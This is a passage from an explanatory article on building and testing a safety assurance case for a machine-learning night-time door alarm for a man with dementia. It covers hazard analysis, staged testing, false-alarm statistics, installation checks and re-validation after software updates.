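| Hazard | Cause | Harm | Safeguard | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm when Martin leaves | The detector mistakes him for his son | Cold, traffic, getting lost | A fixed rule rings the bell if nobody comes back through the hall within three minutes | He could be 140 metres away by then |
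| No alarm at all | Flat battery, unplugged hub | The same | The bedside unit shows the fault and beeps | Up to an hour without protection |
| Martin leaves by an unmonitored route | Garage door, low window | The same | The installer and Ruth check every exit | The family starts using another door |
| Ruth sleeps through the bell | Hearing aids out, sleeping tablet | The same | A vibrating pad under her pillow, then the call to the neighbour | The neighbour may be away |
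| Too many false alarms | The son comes home, a sensor is loose | Lost sleep, and Ruth turns the system off | A limit set before testing | One bad week may be enough to put her off |
| Ruth falls on the stairs | She hurries in the dark | A fracture, with nobody to follow Martin | The bell also turns on the landing light | Hurrying is still dangerous |
| Martin is frightened | Noise, or Ruth grabbing his arm | Distress, a struggle | Only the bedside unit rings, and Ruth plans what to say | He may refuse to come back |
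| Ruth drops other precautions | Months without a problem | Nothing else protects him when the alarm fails | A monthly test reminds her that it can fail | She may skip the test |

Ruth's fall belongs in the table because ISO counts injuries to users and other people as well as patients. Her growing reliance on the alarm is an example of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automatic system too much. Hawkins and colleagues advise developers to take this bias into account.

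Safeguards can create new problems, and ISO's process includes a separate step for checking this. The three-minute rule will sometimes set off the alarm because the son is outside smoking, and the landing light might attract Martin. The company has to go back through the table after adding each safeguard, and test the alarm with all of them in place.

### The evidence for each claim

The main claim is that, within its stated limits, the alarm gives Ruth time to reach Martin and seldom wakes her needlessly. The company breaks this into smaller, testable claims and decides in advance what result would disprove each one.

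| Claim | Evidence | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| Every door Martin uses has a sensor | A walk round the house with Ruth | An exit that he can open without a signal |
| The detector recognises his exits | 100 staged exits across 20 homes | Two or more missed |
| The bell rings in time | Timed tests on the final equipment, with the broadband on and off | Any delay over 15 seconds |
| The caregiver wakes and reaches the door | Night drills in the supervised homes | A caregiver who sleeps through or takes more than a minute |
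| False alarms are rare | 600 nights of silent running | 13 or more false alarms |
| Someone notices faults | Staff remove batteries and unplug the hub | A fault that the unit doesn't show within an hour |

These claims depend on one another. Suppose the detector catches 95% of exits, the signal gets through 99% of the time and the bell wakes Ruth 85% of the time. She would then wake for 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.85, or about 80%, of Martin's exits. Raising the detector's sensitivity to 99% would improve this only to 83%. With the original detector and a vibrating pad that woke her 97% of the time, she would wake for 91%. The company may learn more from a few night drills than from another month of training the model.

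The case also has to record its assumptions, such as Martin's walking speed. If any of them are wrong for a particular household, the argument doesn't apply there, even if the test results are good.

### Five stages of testing

Each stage exposes more people to the system's mistakes than the one before, so the company moves to the next stage only when results from the current one meet the limits it has set. The limits here are again illustrative.

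| Stage | What the team does | Measure | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench test | Replays recordings from other homes, with readings removed, delayed or mixed up | Share of recorded exits that the detector catches | It falls below 95% with the amount of damage expected in ordinary homes |
| Test home | Staff act out exits and faults in a furnished house | Seconds until the bell rings, faults shown | Any alarm takes over 15 seconds, or any fault stays hidden |
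| Silent running | 20 households, 30 nights each, with the detector's alerts recorded but withheld | False alarms, missed staged exits | The 13th false alarm or the second missed exit |
| Supervised use | 10 households use the alarm for eight weeks, with staff on call at night | Needless wakings, drills slept through, missed real exits | Any real exit without an alarm, or two households that turn it off because of false alarms |
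| Wider release | Batches of 50 homes, then 200 | False alarms and missed exits per 1,000 nights, removals | Either rate exceeds its limit, or a missed exit has a cause that other homes may share |

In the lab, the team should degrade the sensor data by increasing amounts until the detector fails. Paterson and colleagues do this with simulated fog, to find how thick it must be before a car's software no longer recognises stop signs reliably enough. For a door alarm, the team can delete 5%, 10% and then 20% of the readings, and compare the level at which the alarm fails with the losses in real homes. The team should also test the version that will run on the hub, because developers often compress a model to fit a small computer, which can make it less accurate.

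A detector that passes may still do worse in real homes, as Gao and colleagues found with their conflict detector.

During silent running, the equipment is on the wall but its alerts reach nobody, and a caregiver who sees the sensors may sleep more soundly. The team has to explain that the alarm is not yet protecting anyone, label the bedside unit, and make sure the household keeps whatever it used before, such as a bell on the door. It should also decide beforehand that staff who notice a real exit while it is happening will phone the caregiver, even if this spoils the test.

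Stopping means the company doesn't start the next stage until it has found the cause, fixed it and repeated the failed stage with new data. The original nights are no longer a fair test, because the developers have used them to improve the detector. Repeating the test also raises the chance of passing by luck. A detector that averages exactly one false alarm in 30 nights has about a 4% chance of passing the 600-night test once, but an 18% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The assurance case should therefore list every attempt, including the failures.

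Medical researchers also set such limits in advance. *Safety and Tolerability of Lactobacillus reuteri DSM 17938 and Effects on Biomarkers* reports a trial that gave a probiotic to 30 healthy adults for 56 days each. The researchers estimated how often people ordinarily have a fever or other illness, then set a limit for each, such as 29 cases of fever or 3 of sepsis. Reaching a limit would halt the trial for review by a safety board, which also received a report after every 10 participants. A small company could ask a nurse, an engineer and a caregiver from outside the project to serve as its safety board.

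### How many nights of silent running?

A detector that gives no false alarms in a week may still give several a month. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the formula for the highest rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, after *n* nights without an event:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For seven nights the limit is 35%, so the true rate could be one false alarm every three nights. For 90 nights it is 3.3%, or one in 30. The "rule of three" approximates the limit by dividing 3 by the number of nights. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use in drug safety, where researchers need an upper limit on the rate of side effects that no patient in a trial has had. The true rate may be much lower than the limit.

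Ninety nights without a false alarm would be enough to meet the company's criterion, but even a good detector will probably have at least one in that time. A detector that averages one false alarm every 60 nights, half the rate the criterion allows, has only a 22% chance of having none in 90 nights. A longer test can allow for a few false alarms.

| False alarms recorded | Nights needed to show no more than 1 in 30 | Nights needed to show no more than 1 in 100 |
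|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 300 |
| 1 | 140 | 470 |
| 3 | 230 | 780 |
| 5 | 320 | 1,050 |
| 12 | 580 | 1,940 |

These rounded figures are the basis for the limit for silent running, since 600 nights with 12 false alarms meets the criterion and 600 nights with 13 does not. The detector that averages one false alarm every 60 nights would pass this test about four times in five. The team can stop at the 13th false alarm, even if it comes on night 200, because the detector can no longer pass.

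This arithmetic treats every night as independent, but nights in the same home tend to be alike, because a loose sensor or a son on late shifts will cause false alarms repeatedly. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of nights by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of nights in each home and r measures how similar they are. With 30 nights in each home and a modest r of 0.05, the divisor is 2.45, so 600 nights count as only about 245 independent ones. The limit would then drop from 12 false alarms to about 7.

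Spreading the same 600 nights over 60 homes would provide about as much information as 410 independent nights, but would require more installations. Testing for only ten nights per home might also miss a monthly visit from grandchildren.

The average can also be low when one household has many false alarms. If all 12 happened in one home, that family would have been woken every two or three nights and the other 19 not at all. The company should investigate any home with more than three, even if the total is acceptable, and add what it finds to the limits on use.

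### Why exits need staged tests

Silent running gives a fair count of false alarms but is a poor measure of missed exits, because few people go out on any one night. In the Minder homes, researchers developing night-time rules confirmed roughly one departure for every 190 nights in a household. At that rate, 600 nights would include about three departures. If the detector caught all three, its true miss rate could still be as high as 63%.

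To show that the detector catches at least 95% of exits, the team needs 59 exits with no misses, or 93 with one. Waiting for 59 real exits would take about 11,000 nights, or a year in 30 homes. The team might also not learn of a missed exit, since the caregiver may have slept through it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers who find no harmful events to ask how thoroughly, and for how long, anyone looked for them.

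The company therefore stages five exits in each of the 20 homes. Each time, somebody gets out of the bed with the mat, crosses the hall and goes out, with the alarm's real sensors in place. The person should vary the exits by going slowly, walking barefoot, using a walking frame, pausing for a long time in the hall or leaving the door open. Paterson and colleagues advise testing with an "adversarial mindset", which means looking for realistic cases that the model is likely to get wrong. A relative can usually act the part. Rehearsing night-time exits with Martin himself might teach him a habit that his family is trying to prevent.

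Like staged falls, staged exits can make a detector look better than it is. Someone following a script won't stand at an open door for ten minutes, or go out in the wrong coat and come straight back, as a person with dementia might. A detector that fails a staged test is probably inadequate, but one that passes may still miss real exits. During supervised use, staff should check the door log every morning and ask the family about each night-time opening that set off no alarm.

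### Checks on installation day

A well-tested system can still fail in a particular house because the neighbour's number is wrong, so Ruth should go through these checks with the installer, or by phone if she fits the system herself.

1. Walk round the house and open every door and window that Martin could use. Photograph each sensor, so that anyone who moves one can put it back.
2. Lie in bed with the bedroom door shut, hearing aids out and the phone on its usual night setting. Ask someone to open each outside door, and time the bell.
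3. Let it ring without pressing the button. Check that the neighbour's phone rings, that they know what to do and that their key fits.
4. Unplug the broadband router and repeat the test. Then unplug the hub and see what the bedside unit shows.
5. Pause the system and restart it. Agree who may do this, and check that Ruth can tell from her bed whether it is on.
6. Show Martin the sensors, explain them and watch how he reacts.
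7. Write down who responds each night, including when Ruth is away or ill, and whom to call about a fault at three in the morning.
8. Practise going to the door in the dark, with shoes and a torch beside the bed.

If the phone call fails, Ruth should not rely on the alarm yet, even if everything else works. She should also keep her old arrangement for the first two weeks, because problems such as a weak radio signal may show up only on some nights.

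One training session is rarely enough. In the trial by Gaugler and colleagues, a caregiver who reviewed the sensors after six months wrote, "Training too short. No check-ins." Families often took several months to get comfortable with the system. A call after a week and another after a month would catch many early problems, and one more night drill would show whether Ruth still wakes once she is used to the bell.

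### When to check again

The assurance case describes the home, the illness and the software as they were on the day of the test. Paterson and colleagues apply the same deployment checks to every update as to the first installation.

| What changes | What to check again |
|---|---|
| Nothing, but a month has passed | Open each door at night settings, and confirm the neighbour's number |
| The company updates the software | Timing, staged exits and false alarms, first in a few homes |
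| Someone moves a sensor, a bed or the hub | The exits and the bell |
| Martin walks more slowly, uses a frame or sleeps in another room | Whether the detector still recognises him |
| Ruth's hearing, mobility or medication changes | Whether she still wakes and can reach him in time |
| The son moves out | Whether a plain bell would now be better |
| Martin objects or seems uneasy | Whether to keep the system at all |
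| Martin can no longer go out alone | Removal |

The family will notice some of these changes before the company does. In the Gaugler trial, some caregivers moved sensors to stop false alarms, which is sensible but may create a blind spot. Attitudes toward the sensors also changed. One husband was wary at first and then seemed to forget them, while another grew more irritated and asked why anyone needed to know when he opened the refrigerator.

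The company can check a software update without repeating all 600 nights. With the households' consent, it can keep the door and motion logs from silent running, replay them through the new version and review every night on which the old and new versions disagree. It should then stage new exits, because developers who use the same logs for every update will gradually fit the detector to them. It can send the update to a few homes first and keep the old version ready to restore. *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion*, a 2026 commentary by the certification organisation NSF, advises manufacturers to decide in advance what would lead them to retrain a model or return to an earlier one.

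An update can also turn the system into a different kind of product. If the company adds a language model that writes Ruth a morning report, ISO's new guidance on machine learning doesn't cover that feature, and the tests of the door detector don't show whether the report is true.

Some hazards become clear only in use. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI tool for diagnosing prostate cancer that could correctly classify a tissue sample as cancerous but mark too little of the diseased area. Its developers had not foreseen this, and they reopened their hazard analysis. Similarly, Martin might learn that the door alarm brings Ruth downstairs, and start opening the door when he wants company.

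### Can a small company afford it?

A full assurance case takes a lot of work. According to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to software that detects pedestrians for a car's emergency brakes, the method produces 34 pieces of safety evidence. Testing time may be a bigger burden than the documents. A company that could equip only four homes at once, like the UVA team, would need five 30-night rounds to test 20 homes, which is five months, not counting travel and repairs. A competitor that skipped silent running could have its product on sale by then.

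The company can reduce the testing needed by claiming less for the system. An alarm for houses with one front door needs fewer tests than one for any home. Hawkins and colleagues also point out that a non-learned backup can reduce how much evidence the learned component needs. If the system used a plain bell on nights when the son was away, the detector would matter only when he was out late. A few pages of evidence could be enough for a phone app that suggests breathing exercises, since a mistaken suggestion does little harm.

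*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes modular assurance cases, in which a manufacturer builds on its suppliers' evidence. A sensor maker could publish tests of battery life and radio range once for every alarm company to use, though a maker of cheap door contacts has little reason to do so. Paterson and colleagues also warn that reusing arguments in the wrong setting can be dangerous. For example, a supplier's radio tests in a timber house don't prove that the signal will get through stone walls.

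Testing costs money, and it may delay some useful products or keep them off the market. But if a company skips silent running, its first customers lose sleep to false alarms, and they may not know that they are part of a test.

### When an assurance case becomes paperwork

A company may write its assurance case after deciding to sell, and then look only for evidence that supports the decision. This has happened in organisations with far more money than a sensor company. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and missed the dangers they were supposed to find.

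NSF similarly warns that a well-formatted risk file for machine learning can cite ISO's guidance at every clause and still not survive serious scrutiny. The guidance lists problems such as sample size and drift (a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change) but doesn't explain how to measure them, so a company could mention both without addressing either.

The most useful protection is to state, for each claim, a test result that would stop the release, as the company does for Ruth's alarm. Readers can then ask whether the test was run and what would have counted as failure. Someone who didn't build the detector should run the tests, and someone who gains nothing from the sale should look for an exit or a household that the case has overlooked.

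The family should also get a one-page version. For the alarm, it would list the limits on use, the number of false alarms in 600 nights, the number of staged exits missed and the date of the last software test. If the listed rate is one false alarm a month and Ruth has had four in a week, she has a reason to call the company instead of assuming that she has done something wrong.

Supporters of assurance cases still have to show that these methods work in ordinary homes. Paterson and colleagues say they are still evaluating how practical AMLAS is and how well it produces a clear safety case. They also list unsolved problems, including how to define precise safety measures for a model and how to check that the original evidence stays valid over years of use. A company that adopts the method can help answer these questions by publishing both its failed and successful tests.
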